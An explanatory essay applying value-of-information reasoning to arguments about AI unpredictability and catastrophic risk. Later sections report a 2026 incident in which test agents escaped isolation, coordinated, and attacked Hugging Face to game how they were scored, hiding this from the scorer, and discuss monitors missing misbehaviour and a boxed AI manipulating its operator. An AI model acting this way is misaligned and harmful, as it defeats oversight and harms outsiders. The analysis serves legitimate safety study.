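Doctors face the same problem when they decide whether to test a patient. In an example from the lecture slides *Treatment Thresholds & Value of Information*, the benefit of treating someone who has a blood clot in the lung is 30 times the harm of treating someone who doesn't. Treatment therefore makes sense if the chance of a clot is above 1 in 31, or about 3.2%. An imperfect test is useful only for patients fairly near that threshold. If a clot is unlikely enough, the doctor shouldn't treat even after a positive result, and if it is likely enough, she should treat even after a negative one.

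It is easy to overestimate an imperfect test by comparing it with a perfect one. *The Relationship Between Perfect and Imperfect Information in a Two-Action Risk-Sensitive Problem* (Bickel, 2008) describes an oil company that expects a new well to earn $10 million, with a standard deviation of $20 million. If the company cared only about its average profit, perfect knowledge of the well's value would be worth almost $4 million to it. A seismic survey costs $2 million, and its results have a correlation of 0.5 with the true value (0 is no connection and 1 is perfect agreement). On Bickel's formula, the survey is worth only about $0.83 million, because the company already leans towards drilling and a weak signal will seldom change that decision. The survey is therefore not worth its price, even though that price is well below $4 million, and a correlation of 0.5 does not make it worth half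 as much as perfect knowledge.

### Good's theorem

The alarm was sometimes worth nothing, but it never had a negative value for a grower who used it well. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that this is true of all free evidence, given certain assumptions. His proof is easy to follow with the grower's costs at a 10% chance of frost. Each entry below is the share of her average nightly cost that comes from nights with that result:

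| Result | Always rent the heater | Never rent the heater |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 0.27 × $10 = $2.70 | 0.09 × $100 = $9 |
| Silence | 0.73 × $10 = $7.30 | 0.01 × $100 = $1 |
| Total | $10 | $10 |

Without the alarm, she has to pick one column and pay the total. With the alarm, she can pick the cheaper entry in each row, which gives her $2.70 + $1 = $3.70. This can't come to more than the cheaper total, because she is still free to choose the same column in both rows. The same is true for any number of results and options:

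sum over results of (lowest cost for that result) ≤ lowest total cost of any single option

The two sides are equal when the same option is best whatever the result, as at 1% and 90%. Schwarz writes in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* that, in terms of gains, the maximum of an average is never greater than the average of the maxima.

Good was explaining why people should prefer probabilities based on more evidence. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, describes how the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson had already tackled this question in 1931. In her example, a card is drawn from an ordinary pack and laid face down. The chance that it is a jack, queen or king is 3/13. Then we notice a mark on its back, and we know that only 1/5 of the marked cards are jacks, queens or kings. Both figures are correct relative to their own evidence, so we need a reason to use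 1/5 when we bet. Hosiasson's reason, like Good's, was that people who bet on the fuller evidence can expect to do at least as well. Frank Ramsey, who died in 1930, had proved a similar result in a note that was not published until 1990, *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended Good's result to evidence that is itself uncertain, as when someone glimpses the mark in poor light.

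The theorem has exceptions when its assumptions fail. Gathering the evidence has to be free and safe, but an X-ray costs money, and a farmer who prods the shell may set it off. The person also has to respond sensibly to the evidence. A grower who always obeys the frost alarm would be better off without it when frost is very unlikely or very likely. Finally, the person needs a single set of probabilities, unlike the cautious bettor at the urn who would pay to avoid hearing about the ball.

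Schwarz adds cases in which learning something changes what a person stands to gain. Someone who finds out who the villain is before reading a crime novel will enjoy it less, so she may rationally refuse to look at a plot summary. A commenter replied that reading a novel with suspense and reading it without are different acts, and on that view the summary has a hidden drawback. Another of Schwarz's cases is harder to explain away. A psychologist you trust completely has put $1 in whichever of two boxes he predicts you would pick if you had no reason to favour either. Somebody who saw where the dollar went offers you a note naming the box, but you are only 90% confident that it is true. If you don't read the note, you can expect to win the dollar. If you do, you will follow it and can expect 90 cents. You do better without the note because the psychologist has predicted how you would choose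 without it. Schwarz assumes causal decision theory here, on which people judge an option by what it would bring about.

### Why nobody can expect to be reassured

Good's theorem gives a reason to look for evidence about a danger. It gives no reason to expect that the evidence will be comforting. For any claim *H* and possible piece of evidence *E*:

P(*H*) = P(*H* given *E*) × P(*E*) + P(*H* given not-*E*) × P(not-*E*)

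So the average of the probabilities that someone might end up with, weighted by how likely she thinks each of them is, equals the probability she has now. Yudkowsky's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* takes its title from this rule. When the grower's prior is 10%, an alarm would raise her probability of frost to 33% and silence would lower it to 1.4%:

0.27 × 33.3% + 0.73 × 1.4% ≈ 10%

Silence is more likely than an alarm, so it can lower her worry only a little, while an alarm raises it a lot. If she were sure she would end up more worried whether or not the alarm sounded, she should be more worried already.

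The alarm is still useful for finding the truth. On nights when frost is coming, it raises her probability of frost from 10% to an average of 30%, and on other nights it lowers it to an average of 7.8%. But she doesn't know which kind of night it is, and her average over both is still 10%. The alarm doesn't make frost less likely either, but it lowers her expected costs because she uses the heater on better-chosen nights.

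The rule also means that two opposite observations can't both be evidence for the same claim, though people often argue as if they could. Yudkowsky takes his example from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and described their trials in 1631. Judges took a wicked life as proof that the accused woman was guilty, but they also took a good life as proof, because witches try to seem virtuous. They treated both fear and calm in prison as signs of guilt too. By the same rule, if erratic behaviour is evidence that a machine is faulty, steady behaviour must be some evidence that it is sound. In the earlier example of the car brakes, an erratic response raised the probability of a fault from 1% to 23%, and a normal response lowers it to about 0.4%. The normal response is weaker evidence because normal responses are so common.

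### Irreversible choices and the value of waiting

Sometimes the easiest way to get a forecast is to wait. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) studied the value of waiting when a choice can't be undone. In *Kenneth Arrow on Public Goods, Public Policy, and Environmental Economics*, Dasgupta (2017) sets out their argument as a choice about developing a forest over two periods.

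A marsh will do as well. If a town drains it, the land will earn $10,000 this year. At the end of the year, scientists will report whether the marsh protects the town from floods, which is as likely as not. If it does, having no marsh will cost the town $60,000 next year. If it doesn't, the drained land will earn $80,000. Nobody can restore a drained marsh. Ignoring interest, the town's expected gains are:

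- Drain it now: $10,000 + ½ × (−$60,000) + ½ × $80,000 = $20,000.
- Never drain it: $0.
- Wait, and drain it only if the report is favourable: ½ × $0 + ½ × $80,000 = $40,000.

A planner who compares only draining now with never draining will drain the marsh and lose the chance of the better result. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages will make irreversible choices too often, even if they don't mind risk. His example was a motorway around Paris that threatened public forests. The marsh's average benefit next year is $10,000, but that figure leaves out the town's option to wait and then either take the $80,000 or avoid the $60,000 loss. By Dasgupta's version of the rule, the town should drain the marsh now only if this year's benefit is more than ½ × $60,000 = $30,000, the expected loss that draining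 now would lock in.

Waiting is valuable here only because the town expects to learn something. If no report were coming, the town's best option after waiting would be to drain the marsh next year, which is worth $10,000 on average, so it should drain it now and gain $20,000. The report therefore adds $30,000 to the value of waiting. Economists call this the *quasi-option value*, which Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, defines as the value of learning if one has postponed the decision. The town should still act at once if acting is worth more than waiting with the report. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter from a guide to cost-benefit analysis, likewise warns that delay gains nothing when it can't resolve our ignorance. Unpredictability alone is no reason to wait, and it may be a reason to act now if the only way to learn about a thing is to try it.

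Waiting can also do irreversible harm. The OECD gives the example of climate policy, where governments have to weigh the risk of spending money they can't recover if they act early against the risk of allowing warming they can't reverse if they delay. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the case for keeping options open holds more widely than economists had recognised, but can fail when people are very unwilling to trade consumption in one period for consumption in another.

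The few estimates of how much the chance to learn matters in practice disagree. According to the OECD, a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica found that the chance to learn justified protecting more forest, but mattered much less than ordinary questions such as how to value the forest's benefits to other countries. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the cost of committing before they could learn more was over 75% of what they would pay for the improvement. The survey was small, and people's answers about imaginary payments aren't always reliable.

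What counts as irreversible isn't always clear. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs only one way. For a decision, we can ask how much it would cost to undo the damage. If the town could restore the marsh for *k* dollars before next year's floods, then draining the marsh now and restoring it after a bad report would have an expected gain of $50,000 − *k*/2. This is better than waiting if restoration costs less than $20,000.

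### What needs predicting

Since a prediction is worth something only if it could change a decision, most of the detail in a prediction is usually worth nothing. For the guest with the peanut allergy, the expected harm from the dessert die was $100, so if dessert is worth $30 to her, she should skip it. If her host will tell her whether the die has picked the dessert with peanuts, she can eat dessert five times out of six, so this news is worth $25. Learning the name of the dessert would give her more detail, but it is also worth only $25, because the extra detail wouldn't change her decision.

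A confident prediction isn't always necessary. The grower in the frost example only has to know whether the chance of frost is above 10%. If she has good reason to think it is between 20% and 70%, she should rent the heater even though the frost is very unpredictable, and a better estimate within that range wouldn't change her decision.

For most dangers, then, people need to predict only whether the outcome will be acceptable, which is also what Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mean by prediction. People need to predict single moves when they have to respond to each one before the outcome is settled. Two people carrying a piano downstairs each need to know when the other is about to step. Two drivers who meet at a crossroads each need to know which way the other will turn, and knowing that both will get home doesn't help them.

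### Doing without prediction

A perfect forecast is never worth more than the cost of a precaution that is sure to work, because anyone could take the precaution instead of buying the forecast. If the grower could protect her seedlings with a $1 blanket instead of a $10 heater, a perfect forecast would be worth 90 cents instead of $9 when the chance of frost is 10%. So people who can't predict a danger can often make prediction less important by finding a cheaper precaution.

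One way is to leave a safety margin. An engineer can't predict who will step into a lift, but she knows roughly how many people fit inside and can hang it from cables that hold several times their weight. She has replaced a hard prediction about passengers with an easy one about floor space and cable strength. The margin has to be larger when the load is more uncertain, as with the dikes. A margin also works less well against anything that looks for weak points. A wandering cow may never find the one gap in 100 metres of fence, but a dog that wants to get out probably will.

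The grower can also limit her exposure. If she puts out only $5 worth of seedlings and keeps the others in the greenhouse, she can't lose more than $5. She should never pay $10 for a heater to protect them, so a frost forecast is worth nothing to her, however likely frost is. The drawback is that she grows fewer plants outdoors. The limit also has to cover everything she could lose. Ten beds with $5 worth of seedlings each are no safer than one large bed if the same frost kills them all, and a small trial of a new plant could cause a large loss if the plant can carry a disease into the greenhouse.

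Reversibility can replace prediction too. Suppose that the town could have had the scientists' report at the start, before deciding anything about the marsh. What that would be worth depends on whether it can wait or undo its choice:

| The town's situation | Expected gain without an early report | With an early report | Value of the early report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must drain now or never | $20,000 | $45,000 | $25,000 |
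| Can wait a year, but can't undo | $40,000 | $45,000 | $5,000 |
| Can undo at no cost | $50,000 | $50,000 | $0 |

If restoring the marsh costs nothing, the town should drain it, collect $10,000 this year, and restore it if the report turns out badly. An early report wouldn't change this. Dasgupta notes that the choice then splits into two separate ones, and only this year's benefit matters for this year's decision. *The Odd Notion of “Reversible Investment”* likewise argues that uncertainty doesn't affect when firms make investments they can reverse.

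The town still has to notice the problem before the floods come, and the restoration has to work. Someone must have checked that the lift's cables are sound and that the greenhouse door shuts. All of these methods therefore require knowledge, but often only of a limit that somebody has built and can test.

### When prediction is useless or unwelcome

If no heater is available, a forecast doesn't change the grower's expected loss. A warning of unavoidable harm has value only if it allows some other useful action. For example, people who can't stop a flood may still have time to carry their photographs upstairs.

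A forecast of unavoidable harm can even leave everyone worse off. Suppose ten neighbours know that a fire they can't prevent will destroy exactly one of their houses this year. Each house is worth $100,000 and is equally likely to burn. If they agree to share the loss, each will pay $10,000. But if somebody first announces which house will burn, the other nine owners have no selfish reason to agree. All ten might have preferred a certain loss of $10,000 to a one-in-ten chance of losing $100,000, and the announcement takes that choice away. Good's theorem doesn't cover this case, because the forecast changes what other people are willing to do.

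Unpredictability can itself be a precaution. A health inspector can visit a restaurant kitchen about once every five working days. Cleaning the kitchen costs the owner $50 a day, and the fine for a dirty kitchen is $300. If the inspector always comes on Tuesday, the owner will clean only on Tuesday and save $50 on each of the other days. If the inspector instead decides at random each morning, with a one-in-five chance of visiting, a dirty kitchen carries an expected fine of $60 a day, so cleaning every day is cheaper. The average number of inspections is the same, but the kitchen is clean on five times as many days. The inspector has to make a new draw each morning, because if the visit came exactly once a week on a random day, the owner could stop cleaning for the rest of the week after it.

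In games between opponents, each player may need to hide the next move from the other. Game theorists call a plan that picks moves at random, with chosen probabilities, a *mixed strategy*. Suppose that a footballer scores 90% of his penalties when the goalkeeper dives the wrong way. When the goalkeeper dives the right way, he scores 60% on his stronger side and 40% on his weaker side. If he always shoots to his stronger side, the goalkeeper will learn to dive there and he will score 60%. Let *q* be the share of kicks that he sends to his stronger side. His chance of scoring is:

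0.6*q* + 0.9(1 − *q*) if the goalkeeper dives to that side  
0.9*q* + 0.4(1 − *q*) if the goalkeeper dives to the other

These are equal when *q* is 5/8, and he then scores about 71% of the time whichever way the goalkeeper dives. With any other share, a goalkeeper who worked it out could hold him to less. Each individual kick must also be unpredictable. If the goalkeeper could read each kick in advance, the footballer would score only 52.5% of the time, so the prediction would be worth almost 19 percentage points to the goalkeeper, and the kicker would lose the same amount. As long as neither can read the other, both can expect about 71 in every 100 kicks to go in over a long season, even though nobody knows where the next one will go.

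## The argument applied to advanced AI

People who call advanced AI unpredictable may be talking about its individual outputs, the abilities of future systems, how a system behaves in untested settings, or the eventual outcome. Some of these are much easier to predict than others, and some have much more to do with harm.

Surprising outputs are often welcome, as with the marketing speech, so *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* recommends forecasting measurable results such as performance and safety, not everything a system does. For example, a company can build a second program that reads each request to a chatbot and estimates whether the answer would break the company's safety rules, without predicting the exact answer. The chatbot then refuses the risky requests.

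New abilities are harder to forecast than average error. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) note in *The Hot Mess of AI* that a language model's average error falls along a fairly smooth curve as developers add data, computation and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). But the model's success at a particular task can still rise suddenly. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish the task 12% of the time. That rises to 36% at 95% per step, and to 82% at 99%. Someone who tracked only the average error could easily miss the point at which the model became useful or dangerous.

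Behaviour in unfamiliar settings matters most for safety, because developers can test a system only in the settings they think of. Predicting final outcomes requires knowing what the system is trying to do, although some people think outcomes are the easiest thing to predict, as with Deep Blue's victory.

### What Yampolskiy's proof covers

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, offers a proof that nobody can predict what a superintelligence will do. By this he means predicting precisely and consistently which specific actions it will take to achieve its objectives, even if we know the objectives. The proof is short:

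1. Suppose that a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. She could then make the same decisions herself, so she would be as intelligent as it is.
3. But a superintelligence is, by definition, more intelligent than any person.
4. So nobody can accurately predict its decisions.

This turns Vinge's difficulty with his story into a formal argument. The step to line 2 works only if she can predict all the decisions, or at least all the clever ones. Predicting easy ones, such as its moves at noughts and crosses, wouldn't make her a genius. So the proof shows only that she can't predict some of its decisions. When a journal published the paper in 2020, the subtitle made this explicit by referring to "accurately predicting all actions of a smarter agent".

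The proof also leaves out tools. Even someone who wasn't clever at all could run a copy of the system on the same inputs and see what it decides. This wouldn't work if the decision depended on chance or on events she couldn't reproduce, and running the copy might itself be dangerous. But these obstacles would be practical and unrelated to her intelligence.

Yampolskiy accepts most of these limits. He says that statistical predictions can still be better than guesses. He also cites Israeli and Goldenfeld, who studied simple simulated worlds whose exact future, as far as anyone knows, can be found only by running them step by step. They could predict some of these worlds on a large scale using much simpler rules that ignored the details. And he quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who expected a world run by superintelligent machines to settle into whatever state best fitted their values. On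 that view, we could predict a lot about the outcome by finding out what the machines' makers value, provided the makers succeed in passing their values on.

Yampolskiy concludes that AI can never be 100% safe, although people can still make it safer. Like the self-prediction argument, this is a conclusion about certainty. To suggest that harm is likely, he needs his further claim that every desirable state of the world can be reached by infinitely many paths, most of them unsafe. This claim has the same weakness as counting possible goals, because an AI isn't necessarily likely to take an unsafe path just because most paths are unsafe. For example, drivers get to an airport by road, even though most of the infinitely many possible routes leave the road.

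### Whether more capable systems need better predictions

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Kuhn take the argument further in *Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI*. They define intelligence as the general ability to act adaptively towards plausible goals, and argue that this requires a good internal model of the world. To predict what an intelligent agent will do, we have to capture its model. A more intelligent agent has a better model, which an agent with a worse model can't fully reproduce, so the more intelligent agent is harder to predict. This is a more detailed version of Yampolskiy's proof, and it is also about exact actions. To the suggestion that a simpler and faster predictor might keep up, they reply that intelligent agents will already have been under pressure to be simple and fast.

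Their more important argument is about goals. Even if we can't predict what a system will do, we might still predict its goals, and build only systems with the right ones. They argue that this prediction has to become more accurate as systems become more capable. A system usually learns an approximation of the goal its developers intended, and a weak system can't pursue that approximation far enough for the difference to matter. They cite Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, who showed that, under certain assumptions, maximising a goal that omits some of what people care about eventually leaves people worse off than if the system had done nothing, with no limit to how much worse.

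Suppose, for example, that an AI manages a factory and its developers reward it for output, *x*, but forget about pollution, which does 0.05*x*² of harm. The AI raises output as far as it can.

| Highest output the AI can achieve | Harm from pollution | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 100 | 500 | −400 |

The mistake in the goal is the same in every row. It hardly matters for the weakest AI, and the AI in the middle row does the most good. An AI that can reach an output of 100 does good overall only if the harm is less than 0.01*x*², so its developers have to reduce the error in its goal to less than a fifth of its original size. Tests on the first two systems would have been reassuring.

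This is a good argument that capability can make a given mistake more dangerous. It assumes that the goal stays fixed while capability grows, that the system pursues the goal to the limit, and that nobody stops it in time. If the factory's owners can see the smoke and change the goal, they don't need to get it exactly right at the start. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Kuhn answer that people would still have to predict the right goal, even with several attempts. But several attempts make the problem much easier if the early mistakes are small and visible, as the section on reversible choices showed.

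The accuracy developers can achieve may also rise. The authors say they don't know whether the difficulty of alignment or progress on safety will grow faster, especially if future AI systems help with the research. As in their contest essay, they think everyone should raise their estimate of the chance of a catastrophe, but they don't give a starting estimate.

### Powerful black boxes

Another argument starts from the fact that developers don't understand how AI systems work inside. Grace, Young and Hart (2024), in *Argument for AI x-risk from powerful black boxes*, set it out for the research group AI Impacts ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad). It has four premises:

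1. So far, people have mostly developed technology by understanding how it works.
2. Developers make today's AI systems by repeatedly adjusting random systems until they behave as desired, so they don't understand the mechanisms that result.
3. Systems that nobody understands are more likely to have undesired consequences than well-understood ones.
4. If such systems are powerful, the consequences could be catastrophic.

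The conclusion is that AI is an unprecedented source of existential risk.

Premise 2 accurately describes how developers train neural networks, though researchers can now explain some of what happens inside them. Premise 1 is more doubtful. The page includes the objection that developing technology without understanding it may not be so rare, since people have found many drugs by trial and error. That lack of understanding hasn't made all of these drugs dangerous. Researchers test a new drug on a few volunteers before giving it to millions of patients, and they stop if it does harm. So if premise 3 is true of drugs at all, testing must reduce the difference it describes. Testing works less well if a product behaves differently outside the laboratory, which is more of a worry with an AI that can recognise a test than with a pill.

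Premise 3, that bad consequences are more common among systems that nobody understands, provides the argument's likelihood ratio. This premise is empirical and could be false for some kinds of system. Premise 4 adds the power to do great harm, so the argument for danger doesn't rest on ignorance alone.

The page's other objection is that the argument doesn't show how large the risk is. A tenfold increase could raise the chance of a catastrophe from one in a million to one in 100,000, or from 2% to 20%.

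### Chaos limits AI systems too

Unpredictability in the world can also make AI less dangerous, because an AI has to predict the world to control it. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) examines how much difference this makes. In a *chaotic* system, tiny initial differences grow into large ones, so any error in measurement eventually ruins a forecast. If the error doubles every day, a forecaster who measures 1,000 times as precisely can forecast only about ten days further ahead, however intelligent she is.

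The page compares three games. An AI can't play noughts and crosses better than a careful adult, but it can play chess far better than people can. At pinball, it could react faster or aim for the calmer parts of the table, but like us, it couldn't plan more than a few bounces ahead. If important real-world problems are more like pinball than chess, greater intelligence will bring a smaller advantage than people expect.

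Some stories about AI seem to need impossible predictions. In one that the page describes, an AI locked in a box says something that slightly changes the tone in which its operator speaks to the next person he meets. This starts a long chain of events that ends with the AI killing everyone. The AI would have to predict every link in this chain, even though each one involves something chaotic. The human brain may be partly chaotic too, with small differences in the activity of its neurons growing within a second. An AI might therefore be unable to simulate a particular person and try out different sentences until it found one that made him obey.

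The conclusion is much weaker for other plans. AI Impacts points out that people's behaviour is often predictable in general, even if the firing of their neurons isn't, and that anyone who keeps adjusting can partly control a chaotic system. A swindler tries the same trick on many people and keeps going with those who respond, without having to simulate their brains. An AI with copies of itself could do the same, and wouldn't need a single long chain of predictions.

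The page also considers a stronger claim by Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, who argue that intelligence matters less for long-term goals than for short-term ones. They cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive abilities than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. From this they infer that people helped by specialised AI could compete with a superintelligence. The page describes this as unlikely, because chief executives may need other qualities, such as charm, and because intelligence can still bring some advantage where detailed prediction is impossible. The inquiry is intended as a starting point for discussion. It gives a reason to lower the estimated chance that an AI could carry out an elaborate plan, but it has little bearing on whether the AI would want to. An AI that can't foresee the side effects of its actions may also do harm by accident.

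### What happened in July 2026

None of these arguments shows how AI systems tend to behave. By late 2026, there was direct evidence about this, some of it alarming.

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, could break into software. Mistakes in the test made many of the tasks impossible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), also published by Redwood Research, describes what followed. Both organisations study the risks of AI. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to communicate, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and data. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could pass without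 doing the tasks.

In their written reasoning, the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. Redwood Research reports that more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main part of the attack soon joined in, apparently because they wanted to help the other agents and thought the research into cheating would be useful. The report describes one agent that judged the activity malicious and stayed out of it.

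The investigators had six days at OpenAI, where they could read about 1,300 full records of what individual agents had thought and done. There was far too much to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI programs, which they say were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators say they note any omission that is important to their conclusions. The broad findings are well supported, but the exact percentages are less certain.

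The incident was frightening partly because it was a surprise. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI didn't know about the attack until a week after it happened. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, titled her personal account *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* and described the attack as a major warning. Such surprise is evidence about the observers. Their expectations were wrong and OpenAI's monitoring had failed, which is a good reason to trust similar assurances less in future. But observers can be just as surprised by good behaviour.

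The evidence of danger is that the agents harmed an outsider for the sake of a test score, although they recognised that they shouldn't. Once the attack was under way, their behaviour was quite predictable, since more than nine in ten of the agents that arrived on the message board joined in. That regularity is more worrying than an occasional random lapse would have been, because it suggests that similar agents would do the same in a similar situation.

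The 700 agents aren't 700 independent signs of danger, because they were copies of a few models and read the same messages. The percentages also depend on which agents are counted. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, and only a few per cent of them took part in the attack. This low figure doesn't show that the others would have refused, since many of them may never have found the message board. But the 90% figure comes only from agents that had already joined a group that was trying to cheat.

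A sceptic can accept all of this and still doubt that we can learn much from it about the risk of human extinction. OpenAI had asked the agents to break into software and given many of them tasks that couldn't be done, and they looked for another way to score. Nothing in the findings suggests that they wanted power for its own sake or wished anyone harm. They also tried to hide their actions, but in the cases the investigators saw, the agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer, not people. An agent that cared only about its score and an agent that wanted to overthrow humanity might both have joined the attack, so knowing that an agent joined hardly helps us tell which kind it was.

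The sceptic is right about motives, but Hugging Face suffered the same attack whatever the agents wanted. If a system will break rules that it recognises in order to get a score, the harm it does depends on what the score requires and what the system can reach. The incident is strong evidence that such systems existed in July 2026, but weaker evidence about what much more capable systems would do.

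### Being unable to rule something out

OpenAI's next steps show the difference between a bare appeal to ignorance and one that rests on evidence. In August, it announced that it "cannot rule out" that a new model, Astra, had critical abilities to carry out cyber attacks. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. Strictly, nobody can rule out such abilities even in a pocket calculator, but OpenAI had tested Astra, and the results made the possibility a serious one. Fortune reports that by September, OpenAI had decided that Astra did meet its threshold for critical ability.

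OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the company paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident and held back some larger training runs for longer. It used the time to isolate its systems better, extend monitoring and strengthen alignment training. Waiting was useful only because the company made these changes in the meantime.

The evidence about Astra's tendencies is more encouraging. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at staying within its authorised scope. This comes from the company's own tests, so it would be more convincing if outsiders had found the same. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* points out that a model can behave better in such tests while becoming harder to monitor through its written reasoning, and treats this as the central tension with Astra.

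A newer model may misbehave less often but also less predictably, and either change could have the larger effect on risk. Suppose, with made-up figures, that an older model misbehaves in 2% of tasks and monitors miss 10% of those cases, so misbehaviour goes uncaught in 0.2% of tasks. If a newer model misbehaves in only 1% of tasks but monitors miss 40% of the cases, the uncaught share doubles to 0.4%. Judging the change in risk therefore requires both the rate of misbehaviour, which halved, and the share that monitors miss, which quadrupled.

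### Consistent errors and scattered errors

Research can measure some kinds of unpredictability directly. Hägele and colleagues asked whether AI models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by being a "hot mess" that does something different each time. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

*Bias* is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and *variance* is how much its answers scatter around their own average. Suppose a bag of flour weighs 100 grams. A scale that always shows 104 grams has a squared bias of 16 and no variance. A scale that shows 96 or 104 grams equally often has no bias and a variance of 16. Both have the same average squared error, but subtracting 4 grams corrects the first scale, while no fixed correction helps with the second. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*,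 which is 0 for the first scale and 1 for the second.

They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all models from 2025, on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks, and questions about the models' attitudes to safety. They normally collected at least 30 answers to each question. In every setting, errors became less coherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Because harder questions take longer, they also compared the longer and shorter halves of the answers to the same question. The longer answers were about as accurate, but their errors were considerably more scattered.

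Model size had no consistent effect on how coherent the errors were. As the Qwen3 models got larger, up to 32 billion parameters, their errors became more coherent on easy general-knowledge questions and somewhat less coherent on the hardest ones, though the researchers call the latter trend noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As these networks got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance, which means they learned the correct destination sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

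Hägele and colleagues suggest from these results that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody intended. In their example, an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

### Disputes about the "hot mess"

Critics objected to this conclusion more than to the measurements. The blogger RobertM, in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, pointed out that error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, not the amount of error. A model with tiny variance and a bias a thousand times smaller is almost perfectly reliable, but it counts as highly incoherent. A rock, which does the same thing every time, counts as coherent. A superintelligence that nearly always achieved its goals could therefore get a high score for incoherence and still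 be dangerous to anyone who stood in its way. RobertM also thought most of the experiments showed larger models becoming more coherent or staying the same.

A reply from the researchers' side accepted part of this criticism. It said that the term "coherence" had confused people and that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for superintelligence. It also said that the study was really about whether errors are consistent across repeated attempts. The revised summary calls the relationship between coherence and intelligence inconsistent.

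*Another short critique of the Anthropic Hot Mess paper* questions the finding about longer reasoning. A short chain of plausible reasoning may support only one or two answers to a question, while a long one can support several. The extra scatter would then come from the questions rather than the models. Comparing long and short answers to the same question doesn't rule this out. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the study counts several kinds of failure as incoherence, though they have different causes and remedies.

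The researchers also acknowledge that they can measure bias only where they know the right answer, so their method can't detect a hidden goal. Their tasks didn't reward the wrong thing, either. If developers trained a very capable model on a badly chosen goal, the researchers would expect bias to become the main part of the error. The Hugging Face attack fits that description quite well, since so many agents worked together for days towards a passing score. But it is only one incident, and people notice an organised attack more readily than thousands of scattered blunders, so it doesn't show which kind of failure is more common.

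### Why the two kinds of error call for different worries

Repeating a task reduces variance but leaves bias alone. The researchers collected 320 answers to each science question from o4-mini and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in proportion to the size of the group, and bias didn't change. If a model starts with a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 4, averaging has this effect:

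| Answers averaged | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 80% |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 16 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 20% |

People can therefore protect themselves against scattered errors with second opinions, repeated checks and safety margins. These protections don't work when an action can't be undone, such as shutting down a reactor, because people can't repeat it and average the results. They don't work at all against a consistent error, because every answer is wrong in the same way.

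Consistent errors also do their harm all at once. Suppose that a company runs 1,000 copies of an AI, and that each has a 1% chance of doing something harmful today. If the copies fail independently, about ten will do harm, and it is practically impossible for all of them to. If they share a flaw that a certain event would trigger, and there is a 1% chance of that event today, then either all 1,000 will do harm or none will. The expected number is ten in both cases. But if the damage grows with the square of the number, because the copies can help each other or overwhelm the people who would stop them, the expected damage is very different:

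independent failures: 10² + 9.9 ≈ 110  
shared flaw: 0.01 × 1,000² = 10,000

The 9.9 is the variance of the number of independent failures. The shared flaw does about 90 times as much damage on average, even though individual copies are equally hard to predict in both cases. It is also harder to find by testing, because independent failures will turn up in about one test in 100, while a shared flaw may not appear until the event that triggers it.

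Evidence that AI errors are scattered is mildly reassuring about the risk of a coordinated disaster, but it is a reason to worry about using AI in power stations. A warning about unpredictable AI is useful only if it specifies which of these risks it is about.

### Can AI risk have a probability?

Even with evidence of this kind, it is unclear whether anyone can give a probability for the worst outcome. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, discusses a model by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne in which humanity has four layers of protection, and AI destroys it only if all of them fail:

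- AI never becomes extremely powerful, for scientific reasons.
- People ban the research that would make it so.
- Extremely powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity.
- People reliably detect and disable the systems that do have destructive goals.

The probability of disaster is the chance that the first layer fails, multiplied by the chance that each later layer fails if the earlier ones have. Someone who knows nothing about the layers might put each of these four chances at 50%, which makes the probability of disaster 0.5⁴, or 6.25%.

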